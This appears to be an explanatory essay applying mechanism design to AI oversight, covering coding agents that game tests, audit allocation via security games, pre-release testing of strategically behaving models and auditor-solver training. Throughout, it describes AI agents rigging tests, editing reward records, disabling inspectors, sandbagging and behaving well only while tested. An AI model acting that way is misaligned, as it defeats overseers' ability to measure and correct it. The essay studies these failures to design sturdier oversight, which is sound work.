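# Oversight mechanisms that stay incentive-compatible as an AI system's strategy space expands

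## Oversight as a mechanism, and three ways an AI's options can grow

An oversight mechanism for an AI system is a set of rules, fixed in advance, that attaches rewards, permissions or penalties to what the system reports and does. For example, a company might test a model before release and give it wider access to computers if it passes, or a team might train a coding assistant by giving it credit whenever its changes pass the tests. The purpose is to make good behaviour the system's best choice. Whether the rules achieve this depends on what else the system could do, which changes as systems become more capable. This year's model may therefore find a way to gain by cheating under the same rule that gave last year's model no such option.

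The tools for studying this problem come from mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested participants would produce it. Economists developed it for settings such as auctions, taxes and regulation. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI systems whose aims and abilities the designer does not know.

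### Overseer, agent and rules

The overseer, which economists call the "principal" or "designer", sets the rules. The agent, here usually an AI system, is the party whose behaviour the rules should shape. Its action set contains everything it can do, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A strategy is a complete plan for which action the agent takes in each situation it might meet. The number of strategies grows faster than the number of actions. An agent that meets three kinds of task, with four possible actions in each, has 4³ = 64 strategies, and adding a fifth action for each kind of task raises the number to 5³ = 125.

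In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) defined a mechanism as the set of strategies that the rules allow each participant, together with an outcome function that gives the result of every combination of strategies. The participants' preferences are not part of the mechanism, so an overseer can change the consequences of an action but has to take the agent's preferences as they are. Bergemann and his co-authors write these consequences as a reward schedule that assigns a number to each action, with minus infinity for any action the rules forbid, so the same formula covers both rewards and permissions.

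The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a rule first, and the other observes it and responds. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model AI benchmarks this way. An evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing test tasks, a developer sees both and decides what model to build, and the evaluator then draws the tasks and posts the score. Commitment lets the overseer predict the response, but the rule stays fixed while the other side keeps looking for new responses.

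### Incentive compatibility as a list of inequalities

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if the intended behaviour is at least as good for the agent as any other strategy it has. Take the simplest case, a single decision. Write h for the intended, honest action and a for any other. Let R(a) be the reward the agent can expect under the rules if it takes action a, and c(a) what that action costs the agent in effort, computing time or anything else it would rather avoid. The action is then worth U(a) = R(a) − c(a), and the mechanism is incentive-compatible when

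U(h) ≥ U(a) for every action a in the agent's action set.

This condition is a set of inequalities, one for each possible deviation from the intended action. An agent with five actions has four possible deviations, so the overseer must satisfy four inequalities.

The list gets longer when the agent reports something before it acts. For example, a model might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, receive generous permissions because it seemed harmless, and then use the skills it had hidden. Bergemann and colleagues call a false report followed by a disobedient act a double deviation. Their definition of incentive compatibility has an inequality for every such pair, since an agent that gains nothing from lying alone or disobeying alone may still gain from doing both.

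As the action set grows, each new action adds a line to the list and removes none. If an overseer has shown that honesty is best against a large set of actions, the guarantee also holds for an agent with only some of those actions, because its list is part of the one already checked. A proof for a small set doesn't carry over to a larger one, because it doesn't cover the added actions, and any of them may be better for the agent than honesty.

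This argument holds only under two conditions. First, the smaller set must still contain h. If a weaker model cannot fix the bug, the overseer cannot use a proof that fixing beats cheating to predict what that model will do. Second, the value of each existing action must stay the same when new ones are added. This is a reasonable assumption for one agent working alone, but doubtful when several agents affect one another's results.

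### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a coding agent earns 10 if the tests pass and nothing otherwise. An honest fix passes with probability 0.9, and the effort subtracts 3 from the agent's payoff, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. Idling has a payoff of 0. With these two actions, the only incentive constraint is 6 ≥ 0, so the mechanism is incentive-compatible. Then the agent finds a way to make the tests report a pass whatever the code does, and doing so subtracts only 1 from its payoff.

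| Action | Chance that the tests report a pass | Cost | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest fix | 0.9 | 3 | 6 |
| Make the tests report a pass | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The new inequality would be 6 ≥ 9, which is false. Honesty is therefore no longer the best choice, even though the reward and the agent's preferences have not changed.

Raising the reward for a pass makes the problem worse. With a reward of w, the honest fix is worth 0.9w − 3 and the trick is worth w − 1, so the trick leads by 0.1w + 2, a margin that grows with the reward. Inspection works better. If the overseer inspects a share q of the passes and withholds the reward of 10 whenever it finds the trick, the trick is worth 10(1 − q) − 1. Inspecting 30 per cent of the passes lowers that to 6, which makes the honest fix at least as good again. But the overseer computed that rate for this particular trick.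 A second trick that costs 2 and leaves nothing for the inspector to find is worth 8, more than the honest fix, so the mechanism fails again.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) created a similar situation in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They gave language models a batch of small jobs in which one instruction file was empty. The scoring program checked only that every job had an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring program, saw what it checked, and invented a summary of a nonexistent article.

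### Three kinds of growth

The overseer's chances of preparing for the trick depend on what the trick is, even though the figures in the example do not. Splitting the reward into two steps shows why. The overseer measures the result of the agent's action as m(a), and the rules turn that measurement into a reward, R(m(a)). Each line of the list then becomes U(h) ≥ R(m(a)) − c(a).

**The agent may be able to take a listed action that the overseer thought it could not.** Suppose the overseer knows that a skilled programmer could rewrite the test files, but believes this model lacks the skill. Everything on the right-hand side of the inequality is available to the overseer in principle, and the overseer is unsure only whether the action belongs in this agent's set. Bergemann and colleagues treat this kind of uncertainty, where actions come from a known, finite universe and the designer does not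 know which of them a given system can execute. A cautious overseer can write the inequality for the action anyway, or remove the action. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, separates capability (what an agent can do) from authorization (what the mechanism permits). Enforcing the permission through technology, for instance by making the test files impossible to edit, shrinks the agent's set of actions, which is safe as long as the honest fix remains available.

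**An unlisted action** is one the overseer never modelled, but whose effects still appear in what the overseer measures. For example, the agent might notice that the tests use only six inputs and write a program that looks up the six right answers. The reward rule still applies, because it responds to test results, which the look-up table produces. So even without being able to name the action, the overseer knows that R(m(a)) on the right-hand side cannot exceed 10. Economists who design contracts for agents with partly unknown actions start from facts like this.

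**An action on the mechanism.** Some actions change the measurement, the rewards, the enforcement or the number of participants. The agent could alter the program that runs the tests so that it prints "pass", edit the record the overseer uses to assign rewards, switch off the inspector, or start copies of itself that collect rewards separately. It could also reach machines that nobody had counted as part of the test, as agents did in several incidents in 2026. The overseer's functions m and R no longer describe the effects of these actions. If the agent can edit the reward record, its reward is no longer capped at 10.

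Hurwicz described this last problem in general form. He divided everything a participant can feasibly do into legal and illegal strategies, and called the game that includes both the "true game". Some economists had argued that an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone, needs no enforcement because nobody wants to leave it. Hurwicz answered that these economists had compared only legal strategies. They had also assumed that some machinery would deliver the promised outcomes. A participant may gain a lot by leaving the equilibrium for an illegal strategy. In Hurwicz's strong version, enforcement succeeds only if every player finds each illegal strategy less attractive than some legal one, given the consequences that would really follow. These are the same inequalities as before, applied to the true game. Illegal strategies include more than tampering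 with the mechanism, since a participant can break a rule and leave the measurement intact, but the difference between the written game and the true game does the most damage when a participant tampers.

Enforcement needs enforcers, who may need watching in turn. Hurwicz thought this regress need not be infinite: guards can watch one another in a circle, voters can dismiss officials, and some devices need no guard, such as car park spikes that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. A locked-down test environment is similarly meant to constrain an AI system without a guard, but it works only while the system cannot remove the restrictions.

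### Every action on a list, or every action of a kind

A guarantee that honesty is the best option can take two logical forms. An enumerated guarantee covers only the actions in a stated list. Tests against known attacks give guarantees of this form, as did the 30 per cent inspection rate. The other form covers every possible action that fits a description, including actions nobody has listed.

The coding example also illustrates the second form. Suppose the overseer does not know which tricks exist, but has good reason to believe that any trick would take the agent effort equivalent to at least 4 units of reward. The reward is never more than 10, so no trick can be worth more than 6, and the honest fix is at least as good as any trick that meets this description, including those nobody has invented yet. The guarantee fails if the agent can raise its own reward above 10, which is an action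 on the mechanism, or if it becomes skilled enough to carry out a trick with 1 unit of effort instead of 4. Rising capability can therefore defeat this kind of guarantee by making a premise false, even when the proof has no gap.

In their benchmark game, Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, then for any fixed, published choice of test tasks there are cases in which the developer's best response falls short of the best model for society, because work on unlisted tasks earns the developer nothing. Their remedy is to keep the choice open and score the model on one task drawn at random from those the evaluator holds. The developer then prepares for whatever it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never heard of, and the loss to society is at most a constant times the distance between the developer's beliefs about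 the test and the true importance of each task. The guarantee therefore extends to tasks the evaluator doesn't know about, but only if the developer believes they might come up. Repeated testing gradually undermines that belief, because each round shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests, unless the evaluator keeps adding tasks it had missed.

### In what sense a model responds to incentives

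All of this assumes that the agent takes the option worth most to it. That could become true of a trained model in two separate ways. The model may work out that it is under test and that its answers will affect what happens to it later, and act on that. Selection may also produce the same pattern without any such understanding. Training strengthens whatever scored well, developers retrain or withdraw models they catch misbehaving, and the behaviour that remains looks like a response to incentives. Bergemann and colleagues describe both routes but need only the weaker reading, in which "preferences" are a compact way of representing stable choices. *Xeno-Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on how language models represent the world, accepts incentives and utilities as useful abstractions for explaining behaviour, but argues that they do not establish that a model represents its own situation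 in terms of profit or self-interest.

The two routes lead to different behavior when the action set grows. Selection directly strengthens only what a model has tried in training, so a trick that would increase reward can go unused until the model happens to try it in training. A model that reasons about its rewards can use the trick as soon as it notices it.

There is evidence that training on rewards pushes models towards the assumption. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program or model that assigns the score, rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The gap between the copies' coding styles shows how far behaviour follows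 beliefs about the grader. Across successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, the gap tended to widen, while the model's deference to other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The earlier experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also support this. In four pairs of models, the version trained with reinforcement learning exploited flawed scoring 32 to 170 per cent more often than its predecessor. Part of that rise may reflect a larger action set rather than a stronger response to reward, because in the harder settings some of the predecessors could not get far enough to cheat at all.

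Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a case where the assumption fails. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, and fitted preference rankings that predicted 94 per cent of further choices. Then they asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work from a prompt that simply urged them to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against work from the same prompt without the urging.

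These results are compatible because they concern different rewards. Højmark's team studied a score that training had tied to behaviour over many thousands of steps, while Zhou and Ackerman studied a promise, made in a prompt, about good causes elsewhere. An overseer who enters such a promise as R(a) has little reason to expect the inequalities to predict anything, even if the model sincerely ranks the promised outcome first. The score used in training is a better candidate for R(a), but a model can still cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a habit involves no reasoning about reward, so changing the reward after training may leave the habit unchanged.

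## Theory: audit and testing rules computed for a known list of attacks

The 30 per cent inspection rate in the coding example addressed one known trick. An overseer that knows of several weak points and cannot inspect them all must also decide how to divide its inspections between them. The standard model for that decision is the Stackelberg security game, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a probability of protecting each target on a list. An attacker sees those probabilities and picks the target with the highest expected payoff. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, report that the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols. The defender randomises so that the attacker can learn only how likely each target is to be protected,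 not which targets are unguarded on a given day.

### Two targets and one inspection

Suppose a coding agent could hide a flaw in either a program's payment code or its login page. If nobody inspects that part, the flaw is worth 6 to the agent in the payment code and 3 in the login page. If the overseer inspects it, the flaw is worth 0. The overseer has time for one inspection, and inspects the payment code with probability p and the login page otherwise. On average, a flaw is then worth 6(1 − p) in the payment code and 3p in the login page.

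The agent will choose the target with the larger expected payoff, so the overseer wants to make that payoff as small as possible. If the payment code is the better target, raising p helps, and if the login page is better, lowering p helps. The best rule makes the two payoffs equal, so 6(1 − p) = 3p, which gives p = 2/3. Both targets are then worth 2, and the agent cannot expect more than that whatever it does. *Scaling Multi-Objective Security Games Provably via Space Discretization Based Evolutionary Search* (2023) defines the "attack set" as the targets that tie for the attacker's highest expected payoff. Here it contains both parts of the program.

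If there is also a third part that the overseer never considered, a deployment script where a flaw is worth 4, the overseer's rule gives it no inspections.

| Target | Value if uninspected | Inspection probability, two-target rule | Worth to the agent | Inspection probability, three-target rule | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code | 6 | 2/3 | 2 | 5/9 | 2.67 |
| Login page | 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/9 | 2.67 |
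| Deployment script | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1/3 | 2.67 |

The agent's payoff doubles from 2 to 4. An overseer who had known about the script would have held the payoff to about 2.67. So about 0.67 of the increase comes from the overseer having more to guard with the same single inspection, and about 1.33 comes from the script being missing from the overseer's list.

The original guarantee still holds if a new target is worth 2 or less, because the agent already has an option at least as good. If the new target is worth more than 2, the agent gets its full value, which the two-target calculation does not limit.

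Keeping the inspection probabilities secret helps less than one might expect. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) covers the case where the attacker sees the defender's probabilities only some of the time. If the attacker never sees them, the right solution is a Nash equilibrium. In the two-target example, that equilibrium has the same inspection probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 if the overseer loses exactly what the agent gains. Secrecy might hide that nobody checks the deployment script, but only until an agent tries it.

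### Inspecting a random share of everything

An overseer doesn't need the list if it inspects a random share q of all the agent's output. A violation worth v to the agent then yields (1 − q)v on average, whether or not anyone had anticipated it. If the overseer can also impose a penalty P on each violation it finds, the agent gains nothing on average from a violation when (1 − q)v ≤ qP, or equivalently when q is at least v/(v + P). With a penalty of 18, inspecting a quarter of the output deters every violation worth up to 6.

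However, random inspection wastes effort on unimportant targets. In the two-target example, splitting the one inspection evenly leaves the agent with 3, instead of 2 under the tuned rule. When the deployment script is added to the pool, each part has a one in three chance of inspection, and the agent gets 4 by attacking the payment code. This is the same amount it got by attacking the script when the tuned rule left it uninspected. Random inspection does better when the overlooked target is more valuable. If the script were worth 12, the agent would get 12 under the tuned rule and 8 under random inspection.

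Random inspection also relies on an inspector who can recognise a violation. If the inspector recognises only a share d of the violations they examine, a violation is worth (1 − qd)v before any penalty. If a flaw is too subtle for the inspector to recognise, d is zero, and even inspecting everything has no effect. Random inspection therefore requires a description of what counts as a violation, rather than a list of attacks, and someone able to apply it. It also covers only output that reaches the pool the overseer samples from.

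### Proposed uses in AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose security games for three jobs. The first is auditing the human feedback used in training, where a few dishonest raters could corrupt the data and the overseer can recheck only some of it. The second is dividing reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release, based on how often the model fails in each field and how much harm each failure does. The third is deciding which of several models should handle which tasks, given that attackers will look for tasks assigned to the weaker models. The attacker in these games is usually a person, or a stand-in for the worst thing that could go wrong, so the proposal does not depend on the AI having goals.

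Real raters would not know the full auditing policy, but they could learn parts of it, such as whose work gets rechecked. Kim and colleagues therefore assume a fully informed attacker as a precaution, since a policy that withstands one should also withstand an attacker who knows less.

The paper is an agenda without experiments, and it acknowledges the main obstacle, which is that ordinary security games have well-defined, discrete targets, while language models face an open-ended range of tasks. Failures on these tasks can be subtle or delayed, or can appear only when several models interact, and the payoffs can shift quickly. Broad categories help a little, because an unforeseen attack may still fall under "coding" and receive some of the reviewers' time. But the reviewers assigned to coding then have to recognise the attack, as they would under random inspection.

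### Testing an AI that cannot tell a test from real use

Many overseers would rather find a bad system before release than inspect its work afterwards. Suppose a badly behaved coding assistant would write insecure code 1 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests without doing so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000. On this simple argument for testing, an assistant with a clean record is almost certainly safe.

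Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, drop the fixed 1 per cent and let the AI choose. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 uses only if every test is clean. A misaligned assistant, one whose goals conflict with the company's, gains 1 from each piece of insecure code in real use and nothing from secure code or from staying unreleased. It cannot tell tests from real use, so it must pick a single probability p of writing insecure code and apply it everywhere. Its expected payoff is

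(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

the chance of passing every test times the gain after release. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes with a probability of about 37 per cent and, if released, writes insecure code about 10 times in 10,000 uses.

More tests do not lower the 37 per cent, because the assistant becomes more careful as the number of tests rises. But they do limit the damage. With 10,000 tests, a released assistant would write insecure code about once.

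Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, obtain a stronger result by changing one assumption about the AI's preferences. Their misaligned AI gains R from a bad action in real use but loses 1 from a good one, so it would rather stay unreleased than behave well all the time. Under the same rule of releasing only after a perfect record, it behaves well with probability

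N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1),

where N is the number of tests. However large N becomes, this stays below R/(R + 1), because an AI that behaved well more often than that would lose by being released. If R is 9, the AI behaves well just under 90 per cent of the time at most. It passes 10 tests with a probability of about 13 per cent, and 50 tests with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The authors call this the screening effect. The good behaviour of misaligned AIs that do get through is the disciplining effect.

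The two results differ because of how much the AI minds behaving well after release. If it minds, more tests will almost certainly expose it. If it is indifferent, the chance of catching it stays near 63 per cent. If it would rather be released and behave well than not be released, the overseer can get it to behave well every time. An overseer who doesn't know the AI's preferences cannot tell in advance which of these cases a clean record reflects.

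Both papers assume imperfect recall, meaning that the AI keeps no memory of earlier episodes. A developer can arrange this by running fresh copies of the system from the same starting state. Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers. The overseer can keep this AI uncertain about when testing ends by choosing the number of tests at random. With enough tests, this works as well as erasing the AI's memory, provided the overseer commits to the number chosen. Without that commitment, the tests don't help. A misaligned AI is certain to misbehave at some point in the sequence, and it can predict that an overseer due to release it at exactly that point would rather back out.

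### When the AI can tell

The assistant in these models has two actions, writing secure code and writing insecure code. If it learns to recognise tests, its actions stay the same, but its strategies increase from two to four (leaving randomising aside) because it can plan separately for tests and real use. One of the new strategies is to write secure code in every test and insecure code after release. A misaligned assistant that uses this strategy passes any number of tests, so a clean record doesn't show how it will behave later. This breaks the models' assumption that the assistant is equally likely to write insecure code in tests and in real use.

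Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works without perfect concealment. The AI can get clues about whether it is being tested, even accurate ones, as long as every clue it could see also appears in tests with at least some fixed minimum probability. A misaligned AI must misbehave after at least one clue, or it would not benefit from release. That clue also appears in tests, so with enough tests the AI reveals its misalignment.

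The result no longer holds if a clue appears only in real use. Kovařík and colleagues show that a misaligned AI may then do best by behaving well until it sees the clue. If one real use in 100 contains such a clue, perhaps a transaction that no test could imitate, the assistant in their example could pass every test and then write insecure code about 100 times in 10,000 uses, ten times the damage in the case without clues. More tests of the same kind would not reduce that damage, so an overseer can do more good by removing the clue or adding it to tests.

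Kovařík and colleagues cite an early sign that models reason about whether they are being tested. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was given documents saying that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It first planned to answer some questions wrongly, a tactic called sandbagging. It then reasoned that this looked like a test of its ethics and, for that reason, answered correctly. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question whether growing capability will help more with building realistic tests or with detecting them.

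The testing argument also depends on the evaluator recognising harm. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", which is the most harmful thing the AI can do without any risk of detection. It looks the same as complying to the evaluator but is worth more to a misaligned AI, so the misaligned AI never complies. Even perfectly realistic tests would not reveal this. Chen and colleagues accept a similar limit. Their scheme suits tasks that an overseer can both simulate and judge, such as proving a mathematical conjecture, better than long projects whose quality is hard to assess.

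### A solver and an auditor that both learn

The results so far assume that the overseer inspects as often as it promised. If another AI does the inspecting, whether it inspects depends on its own rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this with two language models in training. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to check each answer.

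The solver earns one reward if its answer passes a check or goes unchecked, and a lower one if the auditor catches it misbehaving. Misbehaving also brings it a benefit, such as the approval that earlier training attached to answers that merely sound right. If that benefit is 1 and the gap between the two rewards is 2, misbehaving lowers the solver's expected reward by 2 times the chance of an audit. The solver is therefore indifferent between behaving and misbehaving when the auditor checks half the answers.

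Suppose the auditor gains 4 for each catch, loses 1 for each check and loses another 1 if it challenges a good answer. By checking, the auditor gains 3 if the solver has misbehaved and loses 2 if not. If the solver behaves well with probability p, the expected value of a check is 3(1 − p) − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.6. In equilibrium, the solver behaves well 60 per cent of the time and the auditor checks 50 per cent of the answers.

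If the designer doubles the solver's penalty gap to 4, the solver at first behaves better, because misbehaving now has a lower expected payoff than behaving well. But the auditor then finds less to catch, so checking is no longer worthwhile and it checks less. In the new equilibrium, the auditor checks 25 per cent of the answers and the solver still behaves well 60 per cent of the time, so the heavier penalty has only reduced the checking. To improve the solver's behaviour, the designer has to change the auditor's payoffs. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 4 to 9 increases good behaviour to 80 per cent.

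Economists and political scientists call this the paradox of penalties. It depends on both sides playing the equilibrium exactly, which people do not quite do. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues review, higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts. There is also little reason to expect two learning systems to settle at the equilibrium, since each keeps adjusting to the other. The paper therefore uses a separate program, the controller, to change the rewards during training. The controller chooses among eight sets of rewards based on the pair's recent performance, scored on a scale set by the designer in which an uncaught error is the worst outcome.

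The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. Under the changing rewards, the share of all samples in which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. The share ended at about 60 per cent with either of two fixed reward schemes, or with the solver trained alone.

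Part of the improvement came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver gave wrong programs on 57 per cent of tasks, against 84 per cent for a solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer tasks. It tended to decline the tasks it was most likely to fail. When forced to answer, it failed 99 per cent of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 85 per cent of all tasks. The researchers ran each training method only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

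One of the fixed schemes failed in the way the theory suggests. As the solver improved and correct programs became common, the auditor challenged fewer of them. Partway through training it was declining to challenge 99.7 per cent of the time, and most of the remaining errors went uncaught. This supports the claim that an auditor challenges less when errors become rarer. The researchers did not vary the penalty on its own, so the result doesn't test the effect of a heavier one. They also measured correctness with a fixed set of tests, so a solver that learned to pass those tests with incorrect programs would have counted as well behaved.

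Agarwal and colleagues suggest a safeguard not yet tried in training. A judge, which could be a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, drawn after both models have finished and hidden from them. The auditor can then no longer hide the solver's errors by staying silent, and the judge can penalise it for the ones it missed. Because the overseer fixes the size of the random share in advance, the judge keeps checking answers even as the solver improves, and heavier penalties work again. If the judge reviews a tenth of the unflagged answers and never errs, a temptation of 1 requires a penalty gap above 10, even with an auditor that flags nothing. If the judge recognises only half the bad answers it sees, the gap must exceed 20, and no penalty is large enough for a kind of error the judge cannot recognise.

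## Theory: dominant-strategy mechanisms and the actions they do not cover

In the model of a solver and an auditor, honest work was the solver's best choice only if the auditor checked often enough, so the overseer had to predict the auditor's behavior to predict the solver's. Some mechanisms avoid this by giving each participant a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. Economists have worked out the theory mostly for auctions, where the seller is the overseer and wants bidders to say honestly what the goods are worth to them.

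### Why honesty is best in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder, and let r be the highest rival bid. If the bidder honestly bids 10, it wins when r is below 10 and gains 10 − r. Otherwise, it gains nothing.

Bidding 12 instead changes the result only if r lies between 10 and 12. The bidder then wins at a price above 10, so if r is 11, it loses 1. Bidding 7 changes the result only if r lies between 7 and 10, and if r is 8, the bidder misses a gain of 2. No false bid does better than bidding 10, because the bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what it pays.

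Written as a list of inequalities, the condition is

U(h, r) ≥ U(a, r) for every bid a the bidder could make and every rival bid r.

If two bidders can each bid any whole number from 0 to 12, each has 12 possible deviations from an honest bid. Honesty must do at least as well as each deviation against all 13 possible rival bids, which gives 156 inequalities. A mechanism is strategy-proof when honesty meets this condition for every participant.

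In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the best bid depends on what the bidder believes about the rival bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 should bid 5 if it thinks the rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and 7 if it thinks the range is 4 to 12. In a second-price auction, it should bid 10 in both cases.

The bidder can therefore be wrong about its rivals' values, knowledge and bids, and honest bidding is still best. Börgers and Li (2018) point out that participants need not think about one another's motives or rationality. Li (2017) notes in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that participants also gain nothing by spying on each other. But "whatever the others do" means whatever bids they submit, and the guarantee compares the bidder's honest bid only with other bids it could submit.

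Even within those limits, the guarantee holds only if values are private, meaning that an item's worth to one bidder doesn't depend on what another knows. If a rival for a drilling site has better geological data, its bid carries information about how much oil there is, and a bidder's best bid depends on how the rival uses that data. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, note that extensions of the second-price auction to such cases can still reward honesty but generally don't make it a dominant strategy.

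Honest bidding is dominant only if the bids are also sealed. Suppose the bidder with a value of 10 has to bid openly, and its rival bids second. The rival can make the same bids as before, but it has many more strategies, because it can plan a different reply to each first bid. It could plan to bid 9 if the first bid is 10, and 0 if the first bid is 7. Against this plan, the first bidder gains 1 by bidding honestly and 10 by bidding 7. The plan may be foolish, but a dominant strategy has to be best against every plan the rival could choose.

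Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, show that dominant strategies often require severe limits on what participants can see of each other's earlier moves. But experiments and theory both suggest that more transparent rules can make behaviour easier to predict. As a compromise, they require only a strategy that would be dominant if the other participants ignored what they had seen. When everyone follows such a strategy, nobody should gain by switching alone, whatever private information the participants have.

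### Wilson's demand

To predict the bids, a seller in a first-price auction has to know what bidders believe about one another, and what they believe about those beliefs. Economic models usually assume that all of this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson objected to this assumption and said he expected game theory to progress through "successive reduction in the base of common knowledge" (quoted in Ely and Chung, 2004, *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*). Economists now call the demand that rules work without such details the "Wilson doctrine".

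In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris, who later co-wrote *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, studied what a rule must satisfy if an overseer wants honesty to be an equilibrium under every possible set of beliefs. Suppose the overseer has chosen one outcome for each combination of the participants' values. A participant might be certain that the others have a particular set of values, and honesty must be best for that participant too. Since that could be any set of values, honesty must be best whatever the others' values are, provided that the others are honest. Economists call this property ex post incentive compatibility. It is also sufficient, because a report that is best in every case is best on average under any belief.

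With private values, this property is the same as having honesty as a dominant strategy, because any report a rival could make would be honest for some possible value. An overseer with this kind of goal, such as giving an item to whoever values it most, therefore needs dominant strategies to satisfy Wilson's demand. Dominant strategies may not be necessary when several outcomes would be acceptable, because the overseer can then choose between them based on beliefs. They are also unnecessary in some cases where the participants' payments have to add up to zero.

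### The worst-case argument and Börgers's objection

A seller who wants to maximize revenue has a different problem, because the most profitable rule usually depends on bidders' beliefs as well as their values. Ely and Chung ask why a seller who distrusts assumptions about the bidders would choose a simple auction that asks only for values. A seller who knows less about the bidders has reason to ask them more, including what they believe about each other, so distrust of assumptions would seem to lead to ever more complicated auctions.

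*Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely, 2007) gives a worst-case argument for dominant-strategy auctions. The seller has a reliable estimate of how bidders' values are distributed, perhaps from past auctions, but no reliable information about what bidders believe. Suppose the best dominant-strategy auction earns 5 on average whatever the bidders believe, while a more elaborate auction earns 8 under some beliefs and 3 under others. A seller who compares the worst cases chooses the dominant-strategy auction. The argument also requires a proof that no other auction, however complicated, earns more than 5 under every belief.

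Chung and Ely prove this under a "regularity" condition on the distribution of values that auction theorists commonly assume. With two bidders who can each have a high or a low value, the condition holds as long as each bidder's low value is below the other's high value. Under this condition, there is a single set of beliefs at which the dominant-strategy auction does at least as well as every alternative, so a seller with the matching view of the bidders would choose it without any special caution. They also give an example that violates the condition and in which no such set of beliefs exists. *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) extends the positive result beyond single-item auctions, under a further condition.

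Tilman Börgers replied to the worst-case argument in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017). An auction that earns 5 under some beliefs and 6 under others has the same worst case as the dominant-strategy auction and never does worse. Li and Dworczak (2020) summarise the criticism in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, writing that the best dominant-strategy mechanism may be weakly dominated even where the worst-case argument holds.

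Side bets show how this could happen. Suppose two bidders disagree about whether a third will bid above 10, and the seller offers to hold a bet between them for a small fee. The seller earns the fee on top of the usual revenue if they accept, and the auction runs as usual if they refuse. The third bidder has no stake in the bet and still bids honestly.

Börgers, Li and Wang (2024), in *Undominated Mechanisms*, therefore propose looking at the mechanisms that no other mechanism dominates, instead of ranking mechanisms by their worst case alone. The objection doesn't weaken the guarantee of 5; it shows only that a seller might add to it without risk. This assumes that the set of actions is fixed, but once the bet exists, one of the two bettors has a reason to pay the third bidder to change its bid.

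### One bidder with two names

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to several goods. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each bidder the loss that its presence causes the others. Let T be the total value of the chosen allocation, counting the bidder's own true value and the others' reported values. Let W be the highest total reported value the others could have had without the bidder. The bidder's gain is T − W. The bidder can't affect W, and an honest report makes the mechanism choose the allocation with the largest T, so the bidder can't gain by misreporting.

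Suppose bidder 1 values two items together at 8, bidder 2 values them together at 6, and neither has any use for a single item. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays 6, the value bidder 2 would have received if bidder 1 had not taken part. Bidder 2 could win by bidding above 8, but it would then pay 8 for items it values at 6.

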